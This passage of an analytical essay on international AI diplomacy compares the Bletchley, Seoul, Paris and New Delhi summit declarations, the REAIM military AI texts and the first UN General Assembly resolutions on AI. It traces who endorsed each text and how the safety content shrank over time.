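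The leaders backed the creation of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks, and said they would encourage networks between them. According to the UK government's copy of the declaration, they also took note of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises by companies. The ministers were more specific. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they committed to developing shared risk thresholds, or levels of danger a model should not reach without safeguards, and to making their testing regimes work together. This was the most demanding safety commitment in the series, although it was only a commitment to agree on something later. The Paris declaration, nine months later, contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the plan to set them.

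The lists only partly support the explanation that China was absent because of its rivalry with the United States. China had never belonged to the leaders' group, so its absence from that list was not a withdrawal. The ministers' list also lacks Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed Bletchley too, and it adds Mexico and New Zealand. Ireland presumably had no quarrel with Washington over AI. Beijing may have objected to the content or to the other participants, but the lists don't show which.

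China's absence did little to reduce participation by other countries. Of the 26 Bletchley countries other than the United States and China, 24 joined the ministerial statement, including Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which all do a good deal of business with China.

Safety was already losing its prominence by the 2024 Seoul summit. The title of the ministers' statement listed it alongside innovation and inclusivity. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders looked forward to meeting next at the "AI Action Summit" in France, so the French had dropped "safety" from their summit's name months before the US election in November 2024.

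### Paris went ahead without Washington and London

France presented a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", which China signed but the United States and Britain did not. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Press reports gave slightly different totals, partly because some counted the two organizations as countries.

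The Paris text covers access to AI, jobs, energy use, market concentration and international governance. It also includes some concrete steps. A group of founding members launched a platform to support AI in the public interest, and governments welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on work. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. One paragraph covers safety, but it does not address frontier models or catastrophic harm.

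The text said little about safety even before the summit began. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January, which it said "barely mentions AI risks", and reported that US officials looked unlikely to sign. On 7 February the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) presented the text to member governments as the one to be adopted in Paris, with "a minor update in the title". The French may have weakened the safety language to win over the new American administration, though if so, they failed. It seems more likely that they wanted a different kind of summit. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, France aimed partly to attract investment in its AI sector, and it eventually announced commitments of more than 109 billion euros.

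Washington gave no immediate reason for its refusal, Reuters reported, and the Law Gazette said it declined to give one. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) cites reports that the Americans had objected to phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". The nearest thing to an official position is US Vice President Vance's speech to the summit, reproduced in *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned other governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", and left before President Macron's closing address, DW reported. These objections are to a whole approach to AI policy and would apply to Bletchley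 and Seoul at least as much as to the Paris text.

Explaining Britain's refusal to sign, a spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. The prime minister's office also said the text did not reflect British positions "on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Twycross (2025), a minister's letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, repeated the points about governance and national security almost word for word.

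The two governments gave opposite reasons for refusing, with Washington wanting less international governance and London wanting more clarity about it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned London's explanation, finding it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the British government disagreed with. Britain refused as President Trump was imposing steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect it, and the BBC described London as treading "a delicate path" between Washington and the EU. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. The prime minister's spokesman said, "This isn't about the US".

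Britain's decision to sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit is some evidence for his view. Sustainability was one of the words that had reportedly put the Americans off. A government simply copying Washington would probably have signed neither agreement.

### Most American allies signed anyway

Dependence on the United States does not seem to have decided who signed the Paris declaration. Of the eleven participants that had joined the Seoul leaders' declaration, only the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris. The nine that did, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, were all American allies or close partners. Poland and Ukraine, which relied heavily on American military support, also signed.

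Losses were slightly larger in the wider Bletchley group, where 21 of the 26 members other than the United States and China signed the Paris text. The five that didn't were Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey. Israel, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines all rely on the United States for security, and all three returned at New Delhi when the United States did. They may have stayed out of the Paris text to avoid American displeasure, but they could also have sent junior delegations or found the text uninteresting. Turkey, a NATO member, fits the pattern badly because it didn't return.

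So the refusal of the United States led at most five of those 26 countries not to sign, and China's absence from Seoul had led at most two not to. US allies evidently didn't expect to suffer much for signing the Paris text. In the earlier formula, *p*, the chance of punishment, was small, and it probably helped that so many of them signed together. France was also a much less convenient target than South Africa would be later that year.

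### What had changed by New Delhi

A year later the same US administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Its view of international governance hadn't changed, so the table below compares the wording of the two declarations. The left column goes through the Paris safety paragraph phrase by phrase and ends with one related commitment on governance. The right column gives the nearest equivalent in the New Delhi text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published.

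| Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| The benefits of AI depend on advancing "Trust and Safety" | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the foundation of trust and benefits |
| Governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in AI safety | No mention of earlier summits |
| They note the voluntary commitments launched there | They recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" |
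| "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | "Deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" |
| They will "continue the work on AI transparency" | They recognize a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices called the Trusted AI Commons |
| They reaffirm their commitment to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel | They recognize "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" |

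The Paris passage demanded little, but governments did say in it that they would keep doing something. In the New Delhi version, they only recognize things and call further understanding important. The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. "Risk" or "risks" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. Word counts are a crude measure, and the Bletchley text is longer, though not 18 times longer.

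The cuts went well beyond safety. The document drops "inclusive" and "sustainable", the two words Washington had reportedly disliked, along with human rights, gender equality and any mention of governance or the United Nations. It refers instead to "respecting national sovereignty" and national laws. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement, and is attached to nearly every initiative. Governments mostly just "take note" of these initiatives.

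The speech by the head of the US delegation matches these changes quite closely. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said that AI governance had to be local, complained of "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", and accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining an atmosphere of fear. The Paris signatories had recommitted themselves to that Dialogue, but the New Delhi signatories did not have to. He accepted that rules could help the public to trust AI, but he meant rules that each country makes for itself, for particular uses and sectors, which fits easily with "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

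The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated on 10 February, nine days before the declaration's date, gives only limited evidence of whether the Americans got the text they asked for. Its security passage is identical to the final one, and the few other differences are corrections to the English. The draft was already labelled "revised", so any bargaining over safety happened earlier, and it doesn't show who asked for what. India also had its own reasons to emphasize access and development over the risks of models that American and Chinese companies build.

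The Americans also had commercial reasons to sign. Kratsios promoted exports of the American AI "stack" in the speech, meaning the chips, data centres, models and software that make up an AI service. He announced a programme to integrate foreign companies into it, new finance through American development and export banks, and a corps of technical volunteers. He also reminded his Indian hosts that President Trump had scrapped an export rule which had put India in what he called a "second tier". A declaration about making AI cheaper and more widely available suits a country that wants to sell it. India was on good enough terms with Washington to endorse US-led texts on supply chains.

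The United States remained sceptical of the summits. Kratsios doubted whether the change of title from "safety" to "action" to "impact" was much more than cosmetic, and he advised other governments against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) emphasized the US rejection of global governance, while the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement of the same declaration as part of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Nixon and Brezhnev's Basic Principles Agreement had the same problem, in that each side interpreted the text differently. The difference will probably do less harm here, because the New Delhi text contains so little to dispute.

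### Britain returned too

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration makes its explanation for refusing the Paris one look weaker. The New Delhi text has no passage on national security and never uses the word "governance", so if these gaps justified refusing the Paris text, they should have justified refusing this one. In Britain's defence, a complaint that a text is unclear about global governance may no longer apply when the text drops the subject, and the New Delhi declaration does briefly cover the security of AI systems. Still, Britain and the United States have now endorsed the same summit declarations and refused the same one. Four summits are too few to rule out coincidence, but the American decision probably influenced London more than its spokesman admitted.

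### From 88 endorsers to 92

India kept the declaration open after the summit, and different sources give different totals depending on when they counted.

- On 21 February 2026 the total was 88, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's IT minister broke this down into 86 countries and two international organizations, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported.
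- The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has a list of 89, which includes Bangladesh.
- On 24 February the Indian government announced a total of 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs now has 92 names, apparently because Colombia joined later. It consists of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

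Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the American endorsement as noteworthy because the United States had declined to sign in Paris, and as a diplomatic event it was. But it is hard to think of anything in the text that would have required a sacrifice from Russia, Ukraine, Iran or Israel, so others can't learn much from their signatures.

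Of the 58 countries that signed the Paris declaration, 51 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The seven that did not are Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican, which have no obvious grievance in common. Nineteen countries and the EU have endorsed every declaration in the series, counting the ministerial statement for Seoul and New Zealand's late endorsement of Bletchley. They include Japan, South Korea, France, India, Indonesia and Kenya. Neither great power is among them, so middle powers and smaller states have been the more consistent endorsers.

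### Did safety shrink because membership grew?

Put side by side, the texts appear to support a simple explanation.

| Text | Endorsers | US | China | UK | Safety content | Concrete commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible catastrophic harm from frontier models, through misuse or loss of control | Support a network of safety research; meet again in 2024 |
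| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Particular responsibility of frontier developers | Support safety institutes and links between them |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Levels of risk that would be unacceptable without safeguards | Develop shared thresholds and compatible testing |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | One paragraph on trust, information integrity and transparency | Public-interest AI platform; observatories on energy and work; two UN bodies |
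| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security of AI systems; no mention of risk | Voluntary platforms, principles and guidance |

The number of endorsers roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the safety content nearly vanished. The declarations did not need everyone's consent, so a host could have kept the Bletchley language and accepted fewer endorsers. The pattern resembles the law of the least ambitious program, but that law describes texts that do need everyone's consent.

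The increase in signatories at Paris is also smaller than it seems. The list has 36 countries that were not at Bletchley, but 21 of them are EU member states, and the EU had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Countries such as Austria and Finland probably didn't need a weaker paragraph on safety to sign. Another 22 signatories had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration themselves, including its warning about catastrophe, so France didn't need to drop that warning to keep them. That leaves 15 newcomers, among them Norway and New Zealand, and New Zealand had joined the Bletchley Declaration less than four months earlier. A few of the others might have objected to stronger language, but that can't explain why it disappeared from the draft altogether.

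The rival explanation is that American politics changed. President Biden's administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. The Paris text had much less on safety than the two Biden's officials had accepted, so the change of government is the obvious reason the United States refused to sign it. But it explains the reduced safety content less well. France had renamed its summit by May 2024, and the leaked draft dates from ten days after Trump's inauguration, which left Washington little time to reshape it. France, as host, appears to have chosen to make the first big cut in safety content.

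The same administration refused to sign at Paris and signed at New Delhi, so a change of government can't explain the United States' return. The most likely explanation is the changed text, along with a friendlier host and an export programme to promote. The deletions at New Delhi match American complaints about governance, climate and equity more closely than anything the 39 countries new since Paris are known to have wanted. American preferences therefore probably affected this second round of cuts, whether US negotiators asked for them or Indian drafters guessed what would be acceptable. India's own priorities also favoured these cuts, so nobody can say how much each country's preferences contributed.

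Membership may still matter in a less direct way. India's government published updated totals of signatories to its declaration, which suggests that it measured success by their number. A host that does so has a reason to cut any language that might lose it a signature, especially that of the United States, which was conspicuously missing in Paris. Opt-in endorsement lets sponsors keep a strong text, but only if they are willing to publish it without a major power's signature.

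### The parts that carried on

The most durable results of the summits came from work that didn't depend on governments signing the next declaration. At Bletchley, governments backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as the British government told Parliament at the time. This became the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. Independent experts write it and governments don't have to agree on every line, so no one could use the dispute in Paris to stop it. However, neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report. Governments have continued to support the gathering of evidence about frontier risks, but have removed those risks from the declarations that the evidence was supposed to inform.

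The network of safety institutes also survived, under another name. Ten governments and the EU set out the idea in Seoul, and the institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Late that year the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping "safety", a word the US government disliked, was a small concession to keep the United States in, provided that the institutes go on testing for the same dangers. The network has avoided the rivalry between the United States and China from the beginning because China has never been a member.

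Company promises moved further from the original subject. In Seoul, they concerned the safety of frontier models. In New Delhi, companies and the Indian government announced two voluntary Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, the first is to generate evidence on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. That evidence could well be useful to policymakers, but it has little to do with misuse or loss of control.

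The declarations also do less to guarantee another meeting. At Bletchley, governments said they would meet again in 2024, and the Seoul leaders named France as the next host. The Paris signatories listed several coming events, including a summit in Kigali and a conference in China, but not the summit that India went on to hold. In New Delhi, governments looked forward only to "continued cooperation", with no date or place. The series continues for now because Switzerland has volunteered to host the next summit, planned for Geneva in 2027. The Soviet Union would have had to walk out in public to avoid the Belgrade meeting, whereas the AI summits could end if no government offers to host the one after Geneva.

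## The military AI declarations from The Hague to A Coruña

The texts from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) became more specific each time, and the latest has fewer endorsers than either of the earlier ones. The declarations from the civilian summits, by contrast, lost content as they gained endorsers. The United States and China both endorsed the REAIM text from The Hague in February 2023. China did not endorse the one from Seoul in September 2024, and neither country endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

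The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to widen a discussion focused mostly on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments had been discussing those weapons since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single state can block a decision. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, these talks produced 11 non-binding principles in 2019 but made little progress toward the ban several governments wanted. REAIM covers every military use of AI, and each state chooses whether to endorse its texts.

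### Did China sign in The Hague?

Press accounts disagree about whether China endorsed the Hague declaration. According to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters story from February 2026, around 60 nations "excluding China but including the US" had endorsed a text at the two previous summits. But the official list for The Hague, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023), has 57 names, including China and the United States. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* also reported at the time that both had signed.

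China endorsed the first text, in The Hague, and the later account that it withheld support is correct only for Seoul. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) counted 61 supporting states there. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reported that China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial discussion but chose not to support the result.

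Great-power rivalry doesn't explain every missing endorsement, even at the first summit, since a government may also turn down a declaration because it wants something stronger. Eighty governments took part in the closed meeting in The Hague, and India, Brazil and South Africa were among those that did not endorse the declaration. Russia was not invited. Brazil was already campaigning for a legal ban on autonomous weapons, and a week later it joined other Latin American and Caribbean governments in Costa Rica in calling for one.

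### The American declaration of 2023

At the summit in The Hague, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its original 12 guidelines included legal reviews of AI systems, safeguards, appropriate human judgement, and senior officials' oversight of the most consequential uses, such as weapons. By November 2023 these had become ten measures. The final text, which the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces with a commentary, also places military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control".

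Just Security judged the American text more specific and ambitious than the one from The Hague. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) called the American commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN talks. Both assessments can be right, because the campaign was comparing the text with proposals for a treaty.

The declaration gained support fairly quickly at first. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports 47 endorsers by November 2023, and there were 54 by the following March. They included most of the leading American allies in Europe and Asia, but not China, as the South China Morning Post noted. In March 2024 the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting, with 161 participants from 60 countries. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*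 (Akin, 2024) adds that the endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

It is unclear whether those groups still meet. In Seoul, six months after the plenary, governments acknowledged the American declaration among related initiatives. In A Coruña, they listed developments since Seoul, including UN resolutions and the talks on autonomous weapons, but did not mention the American declaration. The omission may mean only that the declaration had produced nothing new since 2024, but even that would be a bad sign for a declaration that depends on one sponsor.

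### From recognizing problems to asking for measures

The REAIM Call to Action (2023), from The Hague, has 25 numbered paragraphs, seven of which begin with "We recognise". It acknowledges that armies may be at a disadvantage if they fail to adopt AI in time, and may cause inadvertent harm if they adopt it without enough testing. The endorsers said they would keep talking, and invited states to write national strategies and share what they learned.

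The Seoul text, the Blueprint for Action, moved some way towards practical measures. In REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the word "commit" introduces three of the 20 paragraphs, which cover further discussion, cooperation on building capacity, and dialogue. The A Coruña text, Pathways to Action, has 28 paragraphs. Reuters counted 20 principles in it, but REAIM's official version has 21 separate requests, most beginning with a verb such as "conduct", "maintain" or "ensure".

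| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Governments "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions | Responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" | States and individuals are accountable for actions and omissions, without "accountability gaps" |
| Chains of command | Nothing | Nothing | Clear chains of command and control, and training for the people in them |
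| Risk assessment | A "need to assess the risks" | Appropriate measures to reduce risk | Legal, humanitarian and operational assessments to consider before deployment, with regular updates |
| Testing | A warning about adoption without sufficient testing | Further discussion of "rigorous testing" | Testing requirements in doctrine and procurement, with each system linked to the uses it was tested for |
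| Sharing information | Good practices and lessons learnt | Good practices and lessons learned, with consultations | National oversight arrangements and methods for legal review and risk assessment |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control over actions critical to decisions on their use | Nothing |

The A Coruña text also includes requests that armed forces keep audit trails and a way of reporting incidents, that defence ministries consider appointing a chief officer for responsible AI, and that governments consider how they would communicate in a crisis. It also mentions that artificial superintelligence could develop faster than the methods for checking it.

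The main subject dropped after the Seoul text was nuclear weapons. Two months after China declined to support that text, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear passage alone is therefore a poor explanation for China's refusal, and removing it did not regain China's support.

The A Coruña text is more precise than demanding. Governments would share their oversight arrangements only "where consistent with national security", and the confidence-building measures are voluntary. Everything on the list follows the words "we invite all stakeholders", so an endorser has only invited everyone, itself included, to do these things. A ministry could still find it awkward to explain, particularly to its own parliament, why it had not done what it invited others to do.

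### Who was missing in A Coruña

On 5 February 2026, the day the summit ended, 35 of the 85 governments attending (41%) endorsed the text, compared with about 71% in The Hague. But the text stayed open for endorsement, and by July the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 names, so some of the original shortfall was evidently due to delay.

Seoul had 61 endorsers in 2024 and A Coruña has 45 in 2026, so at least 16 governments, including the United States, endorsed the first text but not the second. South Korea's foreign ministry named nine of the 2024 endorsers, and all of them except the United States endorsed again (South Korea, Japan, France, Britain, Switzerland, Sweden, Pakistan and Ukraine). The named governments are mostly prominent ones with a stake in the process, so they were probably more likely to endorse again than the rest.

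The Dutch and Spanish lists give a fuller comparison, though over a longer period. Thirty-three governments appear on both. Twelve joined after 2023, among them Austria, Ukraine, Pakistan, Kenya and the Philippines. Twenty-four names from The Hague are missing, and apart from the United States and China they are:

- seven members of NATO: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia;
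- seven from the Arab world: Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia and Yemen;
- eight others: Azerbaijan, El Salvador, Malaysia, Moldova, Mongolia, Rwanda, Serbia and Zimbabwe.

Excluding the two great powers, the number of endorsers fell from 55 to 45, a smaller drop than the headlines suggested. None of the 22 governments listed above seems to have publicly explained why it did not endorse, and some may not have gone to A Coruña.

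### Did the more specific text put governments off?

Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her account deserves some weight because she advised on the process, and it fits what we would expect from the five-state illustration.

The earlier numbers fit this pattern less neatly. Endorsements rose from 57 in The Hague to 61 in Seoul, even though the Seoul text was more specific. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reported that officials called it more action-oriented. Perhaps the Seoul text was still vague enough for nearly everyone and the A Coruña text was not. A stricter text can also attract governments. Austria, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, stayed out in The Hague but endorsed the A Coruña text.

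The requests were also fairly undemanding for many of the governments that stayed away. All seven missing NATO members had agreed to the alliance's principles on responsible use of AI in 2021. Five of them (Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia) are also listed as endorsers of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which includes legal reviews and a human chain of command. These governments seem unlikely to have objected in 2026 to measures they had accepted from Washington less than three years earlier.

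The same is true of the United States, since much of the A Coruña text resembles guidelines that American officials wrote. President Trump's administration may no longer want to follow them, or it may accept the practices but object to international texts about them, as Kratsios's speech in New Delhi suggests. The contrast between the two summits is more informative about China, which declined the A Coruña text but later that month endorsed the New Delhi one, which committed its signatories to almost nothing.

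Neither the United States nor China seems to have published its reasons for declining to join the declaration. At the summit, China's delegate, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry, said that weapon systems should always remain under human control and that countries should abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage", according to the official readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. He also wanted the UN to play its due role. None of these positions obviously conflicts with the declaration.

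Geopolitechs also summarizes an interpretation by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper. Jin thought China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use" and feared that the rules would entrench Western technological dominance while China was still catching up. He thought the United States wanted to protect its lead and preferred to set standards among its allies. He also suggested that both governments saw little value in a text without binding force. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because a text too weak to matter could hardly hold back China's armed forces. Both governments also endorsed the same text at The Hague, which complicates the claim that Washington won't write standards alongside China.

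### The prisoner's dilemma

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves when their adversaries may not.

In game theory, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two rival armies have each developed an AI targeting system. Each can hold it back for a year of testing or field it at once. With invented numbers, the results for one of them might be:

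| | Rival tests first | Rival fields at once |
|---|---|---|
| This army tests first | 3 | 0 |
| This army fields at once | 4 | 1 |

If the rival tests first, an army that fields its systems at once gains a year's advantage and gets 4 instead of 3. If the rival fields at once, doing the same avoids a year of weakness and gets the army 1 instead of 0. Both armies therefore field untested systems and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both tested first. As in the tariff model, the threat of retaliation could hold them to a deal, but the A Coruña text doesn't provide for retaliation, and nobody could easily tell whether an army had run its tests.

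But testing also benefits the army that does it, since a targeting system that fails in combat may kill that army's own soldiers. If this private benefit is worth 2 regardless of what the rival does, the top row becomes 5 and 2, and testing is the better choice in both columns. With these numbers, the dilemma disappears once the private benefit exceeds 1.

Much of the A Coruña text is probably of this kind. Training operators, protecting data and keeping records of failures make an army more effective. A competent army would want to do these things anyway, so the commitments have little depth. The dilemma applies better to measures that slow an army down or reveal something about it. Keeping human judgement in a decision takes time, which is a disadvantage when the enemy's system acts without it, and sharing methods of risk assessment may show a rival where to look for weaknesses.

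The list of endorsers also fits the dilemma poorly. Ukraine has more reason than any other country to fear falling behind Russia, yet it endorsed the text. So did South Korea, as well as Finland and Norway, which border Russia. Poland and the three Baltic states are closer to what the argument predicts. But Brekelmans himself said the speed of Russia and China made both AI development and work on responsible use more urgent, and his government signed.

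Breaking a non-binding declaration carries no penalty, so a government facing a prisoner's dilemma could sign, take the credit and carry on as before. The dilemma therefore explains why governments would break their promises better than it explains why they would refuse to sign. If some governments refused because they didn't want to limit themselves, they must have expected a signature to limit them a little, perhaps because their own parliaments, courts or allies would hold them to it. That counts against the view that declarations are only cheap talk. Such a government would also have to worry that signing the same text would constrain a rival much less if that rival had no independent parliament or press.

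### Uncertainty about Washington

Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about transatlantic relations in the coming months and years, made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. They described no threat or request from Washington. A government may not know *p*, the chance in the earlier formula that signing will bring some punishment, and may wait until it has a better idea of the risk.

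This explanation fits the missing NATO members better than the other explanations do. Poland and the Baltic states depend heavily on American protection against Russia, so *L*, the loss if that protection weakens, is very large. They had accepted similar principles before, when the United States supported those principles. But all five missing EU members (these four and Slovakia) had signed the Paris declaration on civilian AI a year earlier, although Washington refused to. Either relations with the United States had worsened since then, or these governments were more careful about upsetting it on a military subject. Kuwait and Qatar, which host large American bases, might have made the same calculation, but this motive is much less likely for Zimbabwe or Serbia.

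Most American allies signed the A Coruña text even though the United States did not. Spain's list includes 24 of the 31 other NATO members, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia. Britain, Turkey and the Philippines signed, although they were among the five governments that had joined Washington in staying out of the Paris declaration. Britain had made the same choice as the United States at every civilian summit, but evidently felt free to differ on military AI. The Philippines, which relies on American support in its maritime disputes with China, signed a text that both powers had declined.

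The declaration therefore probably lost a handful of European signatures, and perhaps a few in the Gulf, because of American uncertainty. That doesn't explain the whole fall. Nor does the more specific text, since many of the missing governments had accepted much the same ideas elsewhere. The two causes can't be fully separated using the lists of signatories, because some governments may have had doubts about both the content and Washington.

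### One side of each rivalry

Missing signatories matter more for some of the text's requests than for others. A country can train its officers and test its weapons properly without anyone else's cooperation, so the endorsing states can make those requests stricter without the great powers. But the A Coruña text also seeks to reduce misunderstanding and unintended escalation through shared information, visits and crisis communication, which work mainly between states that might fight each other. Pakistan has endorsed the text without India, Ukraine without Russia, South Korea without North Korea, and Armenia without Azerbaijan, although both Armenia and Azerbaijan had signed up in The Hague. Greece and Turkey are a rare pair of uneasy neighbours that both endorsed the A Coruña text, and they are already NATO allies.

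Follow-up has been modest and has come mostly from experts. In The Hague, the Dutch government announced a Global Commission to clarify how armed forces can develop and use AI responsibly (Government of the Netherlands, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action*, 2023). Five of its commissioners presented their report in A Coruña, and the governments there took note of its recommendations (HCSS, *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit*, 2026). National action is harder to find. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore-based analyst, warned after Seoul that the Blueprint would achieve nothing unless countries put resources behind it. His *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) treats that commitment as the main test of whether governments mean what they endorsed. The A Coruña text contains no budget or deadline that would help them meet that test.

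The 2026 text also does not name the next host, referring only to "upcoming REAIM hosts", whereas South Korea had offered before the first summit ended to host the second. Spain's defence ministry magazine, Revista Española de Defensa (2026), reported a formal call to bring the 2026 summit's conclusions into open debates at the United Nations, which has already adopted its own resolutions on military AI. China has recommended working through the UN since the first summit. Moving the discussion there would give China and every other government that declined the text a chance to reopen what the 45 endorsers had agreed.

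## The United Nations resolutions on AI

Unlike the summits, the UN General Assembly can adopt a text over a great power's open opposition. Its resolutions on AI are not legally binding. Each of the 193 members has one vote, and most texts need only a majority of the votes cast for or against. The Assembly often adopts texts by consensus, without a vote. Any member can request a vote, but it can then block the text only if enough other members also vote against it.

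In the earlier illustration, consensus limited states A to E to a strictness of 2. Under majority voting, A, B and C can pass a text at 6 by three votes to two. An opt-in text at 6 would have the same three supporters, but D and E could ignore it. In the Assembly, they have to vote against it, abstain or be absent, and if it passes, the Assembly adopts it in the name of all five. Abstentions make a text even easier to pass. If C and E abstain on a text at 7, A and B can pass it by two votes to one.

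### Two texts in 2024 that nobody opposed

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to speed up progress on the UN's 2030 development goals. In *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, Mishra (2024) notes the resolution's emphasis on human rights.

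On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, which means helping developing countries get the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) reproduces the draft of 25 June, which had about 30 sponsors at most, including Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan but no member of NATO. Within a week the number of sponsors had passed 140.

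The two texts overlap a good deal. The Chinese one opens by recalling the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the American one also calls for fair access to AI. Both leave out military uses. They differ mainly in what they put first, which is safety in the American text and the gap between rich and poor countries in the Chinese one. One had 124 sponsors and the other over 140, so at least 71 of the UN's 193 members must have sponsored both.

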